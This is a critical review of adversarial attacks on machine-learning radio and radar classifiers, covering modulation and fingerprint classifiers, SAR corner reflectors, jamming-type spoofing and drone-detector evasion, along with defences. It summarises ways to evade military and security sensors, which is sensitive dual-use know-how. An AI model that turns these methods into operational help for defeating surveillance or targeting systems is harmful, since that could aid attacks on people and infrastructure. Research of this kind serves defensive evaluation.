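The large experiments are white-box simulations. One classifier labelled the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A. Two others identified individual transmitters, one from a set of 500 Wi-Fi devices and the other from the position beacons of 500 aircraft. In the jamming attack, the attacker repeats one short waveform over other people's transmissions. The attacker optimises this waveform over many signals at once, so it doesn't have to be tailored to a particular signal or aligned with it. The attacker also constrains the waveform to keep the jammed signal readable, because a receiver that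 loses its messages would notice the attack and might change frequency.

The attack cut the modulation classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 20% when the simulation had no fading, and to about 30% with fading and a strong attacking signal. Among the Wi-Fi devices, accuracy fell most for those the network had recognised most reliably. For the top ten, it fell in some cases from 70% to 20%.

In another set of simulations, the attacker tried to impersonate a chosen device by filtering its own transmission. This worked on some of the well-recognised devices, with success rates of 28%, 35% and 62% for three of them, but failed on the ten that the network recognised worst. This makes sense because the attacker relies on what the network has learned about each device, and the network has learned little about those ten. Devices may therefore be easier to impersonate when the fingerprinting system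 is more accurate, at least for an attacker with access to the network's internals.

The black-box attack uses the FIRNet network, which Restuccia and colleagues tested on only five radios. FIRNet takes an ordinary Wi-Fi signal and replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and a few earlier ones. The attacker sends the altered signal, observes the classifier's confidence that it came from the target radio, and adjusts the weights to increase that confidence. The attacker does not need the classifier's parameters.

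The five radios were nominally identical, and the classifier identified them correctly 59% of the time. Impostors that transmitted their own signals passed as the radio they were imitating 20% of the time, which is the level of chance for five radios. Impostors that replayed recordings of the genuine radios passed only 30% of the time, because the recordings included the effects of the path the signals had travelled. FIRNet's success depended on how far it could alter the signal. Under the tightest limit, the classifier assigned every forgery to the same radio, and the attack failed. The success rate was 79% under a looser limit and 97% under the loosest, which was combined with a longer filter. At that last setting the classifier accepted forged signals more often than it recognised genuine ones, so the result reflects the classifier's weakness as much as the attack's strength.

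Calling FIRNet a "black-box" attack understates the access it needs. It repeatedly needs the classifier's confidence in each of the five radios, and Restuccia and colleagues report a training time of six hours. They propose a version that needs less feedback, learning only from whether the target network acknowledges a message, but they give no results for it. An enemy doesn't publish its signal classifier's confidence scores, and a classifier that only listens doesn't send acknowledgements either.

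### Reflectors on a radar target

An attacker can't edit a SAR image directly and has to change the echoes it is made from, either by putting objects in the scene or by transmitting signals. Most of the pixel patterns that gradient methods produce don't match any possible arrangement of objects. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, note that even an earlier attack designed with the physics in mind adds bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow, where there is no echo to change.

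One attack uses corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. The plates bounce an incoming radar wave back the way it came, so even a small reflector looks very bright on radar. Each reflector works over a quarter circle of viewing directions, so four can cover a vehicle from all sides.

The attacker must place and orient the reflectors without knowing the direction from which the radar will look. Lemeire and colleagues search for a layout that raises the classifier's average loss over many views of the same vehicle. They use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate layouts and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. For each view, the program calculates the reflectors' echoes, processes them into a SAR image and adds it to a real MSTAR image. The main target was AConvNet, a network designed for SAR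 images that labelled 99.6% of the test images correctly.

| Reflectors | What the attacker could use | Correctly labelled images that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact view, tested on the same image | 99.2% |
| 1 | The view to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 4 | No knowledge of the view, layout optimised on views 10 degrees apart | 69.1% |
| 4 | The same, with views 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |
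| 4 | Random layout | 7.4% |
| 3 | No knowledge of the view, views 10 degrees apart | 40.7% |
| 8 | No knowledge of the view, views 10 degrees apart | 82.2% |

The 99.2% figure comes from testing each layout on the one image used to design it. Lemeire and colleagues say only this setting matches what earlier studies assumed about the attacker, so the high success rates in those studies mean less than they appear to. The assumption has some basis, because a satellite's passes are predictable and a parked vehicle doesn't turn. But the 69.1% figure is a better guide to what reflectors might do against an aircraft that could approach from any direction. The drop to 37.0% shows how much a vehicle's radar image changes as the radar moves around it. A layout prepared from four widely spaced views often fails at the angles in between.

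The random layouts serve as a control, like noise of equal power in radio studies. They fooled the classifier only 7.4% of the time, so bright spots alone don't seem to explain the errors. But the control is weaker than it looks, because the random layouts kept the reflectors facing four different sides but tilted them at random, and in the paper's model a reflector tilted too far from the radar returns no echo. In about 70% of the MSTAR images, the radar is only 15 or 17 degrees above the horizon. At 15 degrees, if every tilt is equally likely, roughly 44% of random reflectors would return nothing. A stricter control would tilt the reflectors properly and randomise only their positions, and would probably fool the classifier more often than 7.4%.

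The reflectors' brightness is also partly an assumption. MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so Lemeire and colleagues made the reflector's peak half as bright as the typical brightest point on the vehicles. Their simulation omits waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and it doesn't account for the vehicle hiding a reflector from the radar. Some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a sensor, and someone has to realign the reflectors if the vehicle moves against its background. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system.

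### Bending the image

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) gives up physical realism almost entirely. Instead of adding anything to a SAR image, it warps the image by moving nine control points on a three-by-three grid. The middle point, on the vehicle, may move only slightly, while the eight around it, on the ground, may move further. The attack aims to exploit classifiers' tendency, well known on MSTAR, to recognise vehicles partly by the ground they stand on.

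The bending caused errors on an average of 78.62% of test images across eight networks that otherwise labelled between 96% and almost 100% of them correctly. The best of the other attacks tested reached 74.11%, and the one-step fast gradient method reached 69.75%. All of these results are white-box, and the paper gives no success rates for attacks transferred from one network to another.

The result does not prove that the networks rely on the ground, because the bending also moves the vehicle a little. The attack was compared only with other computed attacks, not with a random bend of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from the carefully chosen direction and how much from any distortion absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues concede that realising the bending physically "remains challenging" and suggest that deceptive jamming might achieve it. A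 jammer would have to send false echoes that rearrange the image of a whole patch of ground, synchronised with the moving radar.

### Jamming that hides what kind of jamming it is

A jammer can add a small perturbation to its own transmission to make the radar misclassify the type of jamming and pick the wrong countermeasure. This is easier than interfering with someone else's transmission because the attacker already knows the signal being altered. The physical constraint here is that the perturbed signal must still work as jamming after the radar has processed it.

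The most important step in that processing is the matched filter. A radar sends a long pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band, then slides a copy of the pulse along the received signal, multiplying and adding at each position. When the copy lines up with an echo, the products add in step and produce a sharp peak. Anything that doesn't resemble the pulse adds out of step and spreads out. For a 20-microsecond pulse that sweeps across 10 MHz, the power gain is 20 × 10 = 200, or 23 dB, and an echo that would otherwise smear over 3 kilometres of range shrinks to about 15 metres.

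A jammer that sends delayed copies of the pulse also gets this gain, so its false targets look real. A poorly designed perturbation could distort the copies, weakening the false peaks and raising the noise floor around them. Radars commonly set their detection threshold from the surrounding noise, so a higher floor can hide the false targets or reveal the jamming.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, October 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, presents an attack designed to address both problems. The researchers explain that real engagement data is classified, so they simulated ten types of jamming against the pulse described above, six single techniques and four combinations. They trained nine networks that read the raw I/Q samples before the matched filter, and each correctly labelled more than 98% of 1,000 test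 signals.

Xing and colleagues' method cuts the signal into three pieces at random places, shifts each piece slightly in time, and then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. It does this ten times and averages the gradients, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact alignment. No sample may change by more than 5% of full scale, which they describe as small enough to hide in the radar's quantisation noise and the natural clutter. The claim about quantisation is hard to accept, since 5% is more than six steps of even a coarse 8-bit converter.

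To test whether the perturbation survives changed conditions, 256 altered signals that already worked in software were shifted by up to 30 samples or rotated by any angle. The new attack fooled the network every time, while the success of older methods fell to about 72% at some settings. In a simulated receiver, the peak after the matched filter reportedly lost no strength, and the noise floor stayed within the detector's tolerance. The detailed waveform check covers only one type of jamming, dense false targets, which is especially dependent on the matched filter.

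The experiment provides little evidence about a radar whose classifier works on data taken after the matched filter. The filter would spread out the perturbation before it reached the classifier, so the property that keeps the perturbation from spoiling the false targets might also keep it from fooling the classifier.

### Carrying an attack from one network to another

An opponent rarely has the other side's network, but can train a substitute, design signals that fool it, and hope they also fool the real one. Anyone who relies on keeping a model secret mainly needs to know whether this works.

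Xing and colleagues ran the fullest radar test. They computed attacks on each of nine networks and tried them on the other eight, which makes 72 pairs. Their new method succeeded in 67.01% of black-box attempts on average, against 56.65% for the best earlier method. These averages hide a lot of variation because the networks belong to three families: convolutional networks, which detect local patterns; recurrent networks, which process the signal in order and keep a running memory; and transformers, which compare every part of the signal with every other part.

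| Substitute network | Network attacked | Best earlier method | Method of Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.34% | 76.85% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.55% | 52.73% |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.55% | 60.07% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 36.95% | 42.55% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.38% | 66.50% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.37% | 71.17% |

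Transformers were the hardest to fool with attacks computed on other types of network, though the new method still succeeded about half the time when the substitute was a convolutional network. The new method succeeded 85% of the time against the network used to compute the attack. A simpler method reached 93% there but only 44% on other networks. Perturbations that fit one network very closely tend to exploit quirks specific to that network. Jamming signals that sweep across the band or concentrate on a comb of frequencies were also hard to attack. They barely moved in the networks' internal representation, apparently because they look so unlike everything else.

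Reflector attacks also transferred between networks, but unevenly. Lemeire and colleagues found that layouts designed against AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, more than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts designed on other networks lost strength, and one small network, MobileNetV2, resisted all of them best. Results on modulation classifiers were less encouraging for the attacker. When Kim and colleagues used a substitute with the same design as the target but trained on different signals, the attack lost only part of its strength. When the substitute had an extra layer of 256 units, the attack did about as well at high power as the one that ignored the radio path.

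Keeping a network's design secret therefore helps somewhat, but it is not a reliable defense. These tests are also easier for the attacker than the real problem, because the substitute and the target were trained on data from the same source. Kim and colleagues used only signals from RadioML, and Xing and colleagues trained all nine of their networks on the same ten simulated types of jamming. An opponent's radar would have been trained on recordings that the attacker has never seen, perhaps with different categories. The studies vary the architecture but not the data, and the effect of changing both is largely unmeasured.

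The attack on jamming recognition is also slow, taking about 0.8 seconds of computation per signal, some 40,000 times the radar's pulse length. A jammer would therefore have to prepare its perturbations in advance for the pulses it expects. Xing and colleagues used only one pulse design, so their results don't show whether a prepared perturbation still works once the radar changes its pulse, a standard response to jamming.

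The success rates are also hard to interpret because all three radar studies count any wrong label as a success. MSTAR's ten classes include two Soviet tanks, the T-62 and the T-72, and a bulldozer. Labeling a T-72 as a T-62 counts as much as labeling it as a bulldozer, although a commander hunting tanks would attack a vehicle labeled as a T-62 and might spare one labeled as a bulldozer. Attacks on jamming classifiers raise the same problem, since a radar that misclassifies the jamming may still happen to choose a countermeasure that works. To judge what an opponent could gain, one would need to know which wrong labels the classifier gives and how the rest of the system responds to them.

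## Attacks transmitted over the air

In a software experiment, the perturbation reaches the classifier unchanged, or altered only in ways the experimenter has chosen. An attacker transmitting from a real antenna has less control over what the classifier receives. The degree of control depends on where the perturbation is added to the signal, and Flowers and colleagues group attacks on that basis.

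In a direct-access attack, the perturbation is added directly to the classifier's input, after the antenna and the receiver's filters. Because it is never transmitted, it reaches the classifier undistorted and can't corrupt the message for other receivers. In a self-protect attack, the sender adds the perturbation to its own transmission to mislead an eavesdropper. The signal and perturbation are synchronized when they leave the antenna, but the path and the receiver can distort both, and the intended receiver gets the perturbation too. In a cover attack, a separate device sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper's antenna. One capable radio could hide several cheap ones this way, but it has no built-in synchronization with them. Flowers and colleagues simulated direct-access and self-protect attacks and left cover attacks to later work.

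### What transmission does to a perturbation

Timing errors are nearly certain because a receiver divides the incoming stream into blocks based on where its detector places the start of the signal. A perturbation computed for one alignment therefore usually reaches the classifier with a different one. Flowers and colleagues found that when the perturbation was 12 dB weaker than the signal, shifting the block boundaries by four samples, or half a transmitted symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%.

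Frequency errors similarly weaken the attack. No two radios run at exactly the same frequency, and the difference steadily rotates the phase of the recorded signal. An offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate rotates it by 46 degrees over a block of 128 samples. In the simulation, this offset raised accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%, although the classifier had learned to tolerate offsets ten times as large.

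Radio hardware also alters the perturbation. Receivers filter out frequencies outside the wanted band, power amplifiers distort strong signals, and converters round every sample to the nearest step. Filtering particularly weakens the sign version of the fast gradient method, because its perturbation jumps between fixed values and so spreads power over a wide band. Flowers and colleagues listed these hardware effects but did not simulate them. Transmitted attacks also face fading, which defeated the attacks that ignored the signal path in simulations by Kim and colleagues.

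A transmitter has limited power, so any power used for the perturbation is unavailable for the message. The attacker also lacks access to the victim's classifier and recordings, and so usually has to buy similar radios, record their signals and train a substitute classifier.

### Hiding from one receiver while talking to another

Flowers and colleagues judge a self-protect attack by both the eavesdropper's accuracy and the bit error rate at the friendly receiver, because the sender still has a message to deliver. By this standard, some attacks that greatly reduce the eavesdropper's accuracy are useless because they cause too many bit errors at the friendly receiver.

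Binary phase-shift keying leaves the most room for perturbation because its two constellation points are far apart. At SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal reduced the classifier's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable rise in bit errors. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 8 dB weaker than the signal required the sender to transmit about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate, and an eavesdropper at the same SNR still identified the modulation a fifth of the time. Reducing that to zero required a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal and about 4 dB of extra power.

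Those 4 dB also help the eavesdropper by extending the signal's range by about 58% in free space. The sender hides its modulation but can be detected over about two and a half times the area.

Perturbations cause more bit errors in modulations with more positions. With eight phase positions, a perturbation 8 dB below the signal causes bit errors even without noise. With sixteen positions, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal makes about 16% of the bits wrong without noise, and in many of the simulated cases such an attack hurt the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) shows in a similar setting that the sender can reduce the friendly receiver's bit errors by lowering the data rate, without improving the eavesdropper's classification.

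All of this assumes that the eavesdropper keeps using a classifier the perturbation can fool. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) study how an eavesdropper can resist such perturbations. Their transmitter computes its perturbation against the friendly receiver's network and relies on it transferring to the eavesdropper's. On real Wi-Fi data, an eavesdropper that analysed the signal jointly in time and frequency identified devices about as well as the friendly receiver did. The transmitter had no information about this method, so the result doesn't show what a better-informed transmitter could do.

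### The first tests with real radios

A paper with "over the air" in its title may still describe a simulation, as *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) does. Real tests became practical with software-defined radios, general-purpose devices that process signals in software. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues believed they were the first to transmit perturbations and show that the message remained readable. They worked for a small company under a US Navy contract and aimed to keep a friendly transmission from triggering an enemy's jammer.

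The experiment used two radios placed 4 to 16 feet apart (1.2 to 4.9 metres), with transmission at 5 GHz. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but used perturbations that were either universal or specific only to a modulation, because computing a new one for every block would take too long. At 4 feet, accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7% lower for perturbed ones. Increasing the distance to 16 feet weakened the signal by 11.8 dB but changed each figure by less than 1%.

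Sandler and colleagues transmitted random noise of equal power and a shuffled copy of the perturbation as controls. Both barely lowered accuracy, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern. With the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the bit error rate rose by less than 1% compared with noise of equal power. They also tried a cover attack, in which a second radio sent the perturbation with random delays. The attack lost only a moderate part of its effect.

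A cable joined the clocks of the two radios, which made the attack easier by removing the frequency offset. Without the cable, two oscillators that differ by two parts in a million would be 10 kHz apart at 5 GHz. At ten million samples a second, the perturbation would then turn through a full circle relative to the signal within one block of 1,024 samples. Sandler and colleagues had to train their perturbations on randomly rotated signals to make them work on a real path. That training may also help against slow rotation, but the cabled test can't show whether it does.

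The over-the-air tests also used only very clean signals, which started out more than 25 dB above the noise. In the same study's simulations, adding enough noise after the perturbation made the universal attacks fail completely, while perturbations computed for each signal still worked.

### Catching a packet in time

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with almost no knowledge of the target system. They added the perturbations in software, however, which Flowers and colleagues would classify as direct access.

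Ma and colleagues used real recordings of twenty transmitters, in two groups of ten, for LoRa, a low-power radio system for sensors. A software-defined radio recorded them at 868.1 MHz from two metres away, in an office with a clear line of sight. They trained three types of network on 36,000 packets per device, and accuracy stayed above 92% on later days.

An attacker who knew the convolutional network and computed a perturbation for each packet cut the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% with perturbations 30 dB weaker than the signal. Impersonating a chosen device took more power. With perturbations 30 dB below the signal, the network attributed only 21.3% of packets to the chosen device. This share rose to 71.6% at 25 dB below the signal and 98.9% at 5 dB below it, where the perturbation had almost a third of the signal's power.

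Nobody can compute a perturbation for a packet that is already in the air, so the more realistic tests used universal perturbations, which are computed in advance and applied to any packet. These never made the networks misclassify more than about 90% of packets, because at high power the network assigned every packet to the same device, and the tenth of the packets that came from that device counted as correct. The power needed depended heavily on the network. A universal perturbation about 40 dB below the signal made one recurrent network misclassify about 80% of packets, whereas the convolutional network required one about 24 dB stronger for a similar result. The perturbation's age mattered less, since one computed from packets recorded in August and September 2022 still worked about as well on recordings from the following January.

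Timing is where the study adds most. A LoRa packet opens with a preamble of eight identical symbols, which receivers use to lock on and the network uses to identify the device. At these settings the preamble lasts about 8 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of adding the same universal perturbation:

- Perfect alignment, with the perturbation covering the whole packet from its first sample. A real attacker can't do this because it doesn't know when a packet will start.
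- Detection first. The attacker listens to the first two preamble symbols, waits up to another millisecond for processing and travel time, and then transmits. By then between a quarter and 37% of the preamble has passed undisturbed.
- No synchronisation. The attacker repeats the perturbation continuously and lets it fall where it may.

Perfect alignment worked best, detection first came next and unsynchronised transmission did worse. With more power, the detect-first attack could approach the aligned one.

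LoRa signals are unusually slow, which gives an attacker time to synchronise with them. The preamble of an ordinary Wi-Fi packet lasts only about 16 microseconds, in which a radio wave travels less than 5 kilometres. An attacker who has to recognise the packet before transmitting, and whose signal travels a few kilometres further than the victim's, will miss the preamble altogether. Attacks on such fast signals therefore have to be unsynchronised.

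In the hardest test, which combined all the handicaps, the attacker trained a substitute network of a different type on the first group of transmitters, detected each packet before adding the perturbation, and attacked a convolutional network trained on the second group. With a perturbation 18 dB below the signal, the target network misidentified 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%). Noise of the same strength caused errors on only about 0.4% of packets.

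That is strong evidence that universal perturbations carry over between devices and networks, but weaker evidence that they would work when transmitted. Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the processed spectrogram that the network reads, which shows the signal's strength over time and frequency after earlier steps have removed the effects of the path. A radio attacker would need a waveform that produces the same change after processing, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether one exists. The 18 dB compares the perturbation with the processed signal, so it isn't a transmitter power. Both groups of devices were also recorded through the same type of receiver in the same kind of room, and the second group's devices were all of a model that made up half of the first.

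### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted their attacks over the air. They targeted detectors that receive a drone's own radio signals, turn the I/Q samples into a spectrogram, and use an object detector of the kind built for photographs to draw a box around each drone's transmission. They tested Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO.

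Gazit and colleagues computed a single waveform to hide the attacker's type of drone while leaving other types visible, so that the operators don't notice a fault. The waveform was about half a millisecond long, and a separate transmitter repeated it in a loop. They shifted it randomly in time during the computation so that it needs no synchronisation, and limited its average power to a tenth of the drone signal's. The drones were four DJI models (the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600), and the receiver, an Analog Devices transceiver, covered the 2.4 GHz band at 122.88 million samples a second.

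The reported over-the-air results cover only the Mavic 2 Zoom. The table gives the share of its signals that each detector missed, without and with the attack.

| Detector | 3 metres | 5 metres | 7 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7% → 100% | 0.9% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0% → 100% | 0.2% → 100% | 1.3% → 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7% → 71.5% | 5.2% → 100% | 9.6% → 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4% → 100% | 1.7% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% |
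| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% → 90.3% | 2.9% → 90.7% | 7.6% → 87.5% |

The detectors missed between 2.9% and 18.3% of the other drones' signals during the attack, compared with 1.1% to 14.7% without it. Faster R-CNN found more of them during the attack at every distance, so part of the difference between recordings is probably due to chance.

The over-the-air tests had no baseline of equal-power noise. Gazit and colleagues ran that baseline only in software, where noise as strong as the perturbation left detection of the Mavic 2 Zoom unchanged. The missing baseline matters because the attack looks stronger over the air than in software. In the software tests, the type of perturbation used over the air lowered average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector, from between 0.90 and 0.98 to between 0.23 and 0.54, a serious but incomplete loss of detection. Part of the difference may come from the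 scoring, since the over-the-air tests counted any detection with a confidence below 0.4 as a miss. Something else about the extra transmission may also have disturbed the receiver, although the team matched its received power to the software tests. Sending plain noise from the same transmitter would have separated these explanations.

The attacker also knew a good deal about the detectors and their training data. Gazit and colleagues computed the waveform before transmission, using substitutes for all five detectors trained on a separate part of the same collection of recordings. When they left the victim's type of detector out of the substitutes in a software test, average precision under attack was higher for all five detectors, between 0.33 and 0.64. Results for the other drones varied widely. For the Mavic Pro, the software attack left one detector with an average precision of 0.23 and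 another with 0.92.

The drones were switched on but not flying, and the hidden one stayed on a single channel that the team had chosen in advance. The study also doesn't measure whether the hidden drone and its controller could still exchange data, which is the criterion Flowers and colleagues apply to an attacker hiding its own signal. If the perturbation reaches the controller at a tenth of the drone's power, it limits the signal-to-interference ratio to 10 dB, however close the drone and controller are.

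### Objects in front of real radars

Physical tests of attacks on radar are most advanced for cars. Car radars work at wavelengths of a few millimetres, and newer ones pass their measurements to a neural network that labels vehicles and pedestrians. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) hid a real vehicle from such a network with two small objects disguised as car signs. Each object is a 3D-printed base covered in metal-foil tiles, set at different angles so that some reflect a strong echo back to the radar and others reflect most of the signal elsewhere. The average cost was $10, and the attack succeeded 93% of the time in physical tests, including while the radar was approaching. It also worked against different backgrounds.

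The tiles need no timing because they only reflect the radar's own signal. Earlier attacks on car radar transmitted false echoes, which often had to be synchronised to less than a billionth of a second. Zhu and colleagues found that those attacks changed the raw measurements without reliably fooling the network that processes them. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends the idea to a test car that combines three kinds of sensor, where two small objects again kept a vehicle hidden. Active transmitters have also improved. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a system that estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time and then adds false objects or removes or moves real ones.

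Radars without learned components can fail in this way too. Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, tested reflectors against a commercial radar with a conventional detector of the kind that guards buildings and borders. The detector sets its threshold from the surroundings, as many radars do. A set of moving reflectors costing less than $100 made the surroundings bright enough to hide a walking person and a robot, indoors and outdoors. The attack worked with some radar settings and failed with others, and the attacker had to know the radar's position and the detector's parameters. A fair test of a learned radar would run the same objects past a conventional detector, to measure how much of the weakness comes from learning.

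The open literature contains no experiments with over-the-air attacks on synthetic aperture radar, the kind of radar that matters most for recognising military vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues point out that even the attacks researchers call physical are simulations. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls them "pseudo-physical" because they use a model of how metal scatters radar waves but change only the finished image. In the survey's T-72 example, adding a corner reflector caused errors in 12.2% of cases, and adjusting the reflector's surface roughness raised this to 85.6%, which suggests that such details could matter a great deal.

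No one has published a test in which an aircraft flies past a parked vehicle with reflectors in the computed positions, and then past the same vehicle with the same reflectors in arbitrary positions. Military red teams may have done something like this.

### From metres to kilometres

In free space, a signal that travels 7 kilometres instead of 7 metres arrives 60 dB weaker. A perturbation sent from the same place as the signal, such as from a transmitter on the drone, weakens by the same amount, but the receiver's noise does not. Once the signal is only 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal is no stronger than the noise. Simulations by Sandler and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations, the only kind an attacker can send without knowing the message in advance, work poorly in these conditions.

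| Study | What the attacker knew or controlled | Setting | Effect | Distance from operational conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues | The classifier's parameters | Two software radios, up to 4.9 m apart | Accuracy fell far more than under equal-power noise | Strong signals, clocks joined by cable |
| Ma and colleagues | The radio protocol, but not the victim's network or devices | LoRa devices recorded at 2 m | 81.7% of packets misidentified, about 0.4% with noise | Perturbation never transmitted |
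| Gazit and colleagues | Substitutes for all five detectors | Idle drones in an office, 3 to 7 m | 71.5% to 100% of one drone's signals missed | No flight, no channel changes, no transmitted noise baseline |
| Zhu and colleagues | Control of the vehicle to be hidden | Real vehicle and car radar | 93% success | Short-range civilian radar |
| Akinwale and colleagues | The radar's position and detector settings | Person and robot, indoors and outdoors | Hidden under some settings only | One commercial radar, no learned detector |

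The car-radar tests come closest to their targets' real operating conditions, since car radars do look at nearby vehicles on ordinary roads. Their attack also depends least on the receiver's noise, because the echoes from the tiles strengthen and weaken with the echo of the vehicle they are fixed to. That would also hold for a military radar at longer range, but the network, wavelength and viewing angles would differ, and a tile layout that hides a car from the car behind it may have no effect on a radar looking down from the air.

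## Defences and the attackers they were tested against

Most classifiers in these attack experiments had no protection. Engineers can protect a classifier by training it on attacked signals or, once it is in use, by cleaning each signal, rejecting doubtful ones or raising an alarm. Nearly every published defence improves robust accuracy, the share of attacked signals that the classifier labels correctly. Most also reduce clean accuracy, the share it labels correctly when nobody is attacking. How far a reported gain can be trusted depends on whether the testers designed their attack with the defence in mind.

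### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training adds perturbed signals, with their correct labels, to the training set. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) tested the simplest version in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. They retrained VT-CNN2 on RadioML 2016.10a signals in which the fast gradient sign method had shifted every I and Q value by 0.005. The retrained network did better than the original against attacks of about that size, but it could do worse against much weaker ones.

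The defence first uses a separate network to estimate the perturbation size as zero, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, then sends the signal to a classifier trained for that size. The estimate was correct 72% of the time and within one level about 97% of the time. Against the largest perturbation, accuracy rose from about 10%, close to chance for eleven modulations, to about 60%. On clean signals, the system reached about 76% at high SNR but did worse than the original network, especially between −10 and 10 dB. Part of that loss probably comes from the estimator, which misclassified 31% of clean signals as attacked.

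The perturbations in this test were well above the conventional level for a nearly imperceptible attack, a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of 0 dB. In the paper's plots, the signals' values stay within about ±0.015, so changing each one by 0.005 adds a perturbation at most about 10 dB weaker than the signal. At an SNR of 16 dB, the PNR is therefore about 6 dB or more.

The gain also depended on the attack method. The system trained on fast-gradient perturbations gained only 8% against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Retraining on DeepFool perturbations raised accuracy to 57%. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) similarly reports that adversarial training does fairly well when the training attack matches the one used in testing.

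In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained radar image classifiers for small hardware. They trained on MSTAR images perturbed by ten steps of projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. They attacked the finished network with twenty steps. Their main network labelled 97.57% of clean images and 75.71% of attacked ones correctly. Another design, Two-Stream, did better under attack (83.79%) and worse on clean images (94.76%).

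These results have no undefended baseline. As a rough comparison, the accuracy of an undefended MSTAR classifier in the smoothing experiments of Brignac and colleagues fell to about 18% when each pixel changed by only a sixteenth as much. On ships, with five classes and only 500 training images, accuracy was 54.5% on clean images and 42.4% under attack, so training on attacks did not make up for scarce data.

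Adversarial training often needs larger networks, which is a problem on a satellite or a missile. Wickramasinghe and colleagues removed the least useful channels and stored most weights as 8-bit integers. This shrank the main network from 1.96 to 0.54 megabytes and lowered robust accuracy by about two points. It also cut the time per image from 17.4 to 5.0 milliseconds on a reconfigurable chip comparable to those in spacecraft. A more aggressive version took 3.3 milliseconds and had a robust accuracy of 70.76%.

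Distillation is another way to get a small robust network. A large "teacher" network goes through adversarial training, and a smaller "student" then learns to imitate it. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to transformers, which split a signal into patches and compute an attention map of how strongly each patch influences the others. The student learns to label attacked signals correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps on the same signals. It has 230,699 parameters, compared with the teacher's 801,675. The group first published the method in 2023.

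On RadioML 2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, the distilled student network classified 71.7% of signals correctly under a fast gradient attack at a PNR of −10 dB, about 17 points more than an ordinary transformer. Under projected gradient descent at the same power, it classified about 63% correctly. Direct adversarial training gave 51% for a network of the student's size and 63% for the large network, so distillation made up for the accuracy lost by using a smaller network, though it requires training two networks.

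### Cleaning, rejecting and flagging signals

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the signal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained one by mixing clean signals x with random noise in varying proportions,

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·noise

and training a network to recover x. In use, the received signal goes into the network with t set to 0.85, as if it were 85% clean, and the output goes to the classifier. The denoiser trains only on clean signals and noise, so it needs no examples of attacks. Training took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, against 14.68 for adversarial training.

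The denoiser was tested on the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. With t at 0.85, the system labelled 70.0% of clean signals correctly, compared with about 63.5% for an adversarially trained classifier. Under projected gradient descent that changed each value by up to 0.1, its accuracy was 42.3%, at least a fifth higher in relative terms than the adversarially trained classifier's. Under DeepFool, its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 30.2% for the adversarially trained classifier.

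Heavier cleaning (a lower t) also erases details that distinguish one modulation from another. Clean accuracy fell from 80.4% at t = 0.9 to 37.7% at t = 0.7. Accuracy against the strongest projected gradient attack never exceeded 39.8% in that range, and heavier cleaning improved it by only a few points. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler also tested an autoencoder, an older type of denoiser that compresses the signal and rebuilds it. It raised accuracy to about 50% when the perturbation was 0.001, but accuracy fell back to nearly 10% as the perturbation grew.

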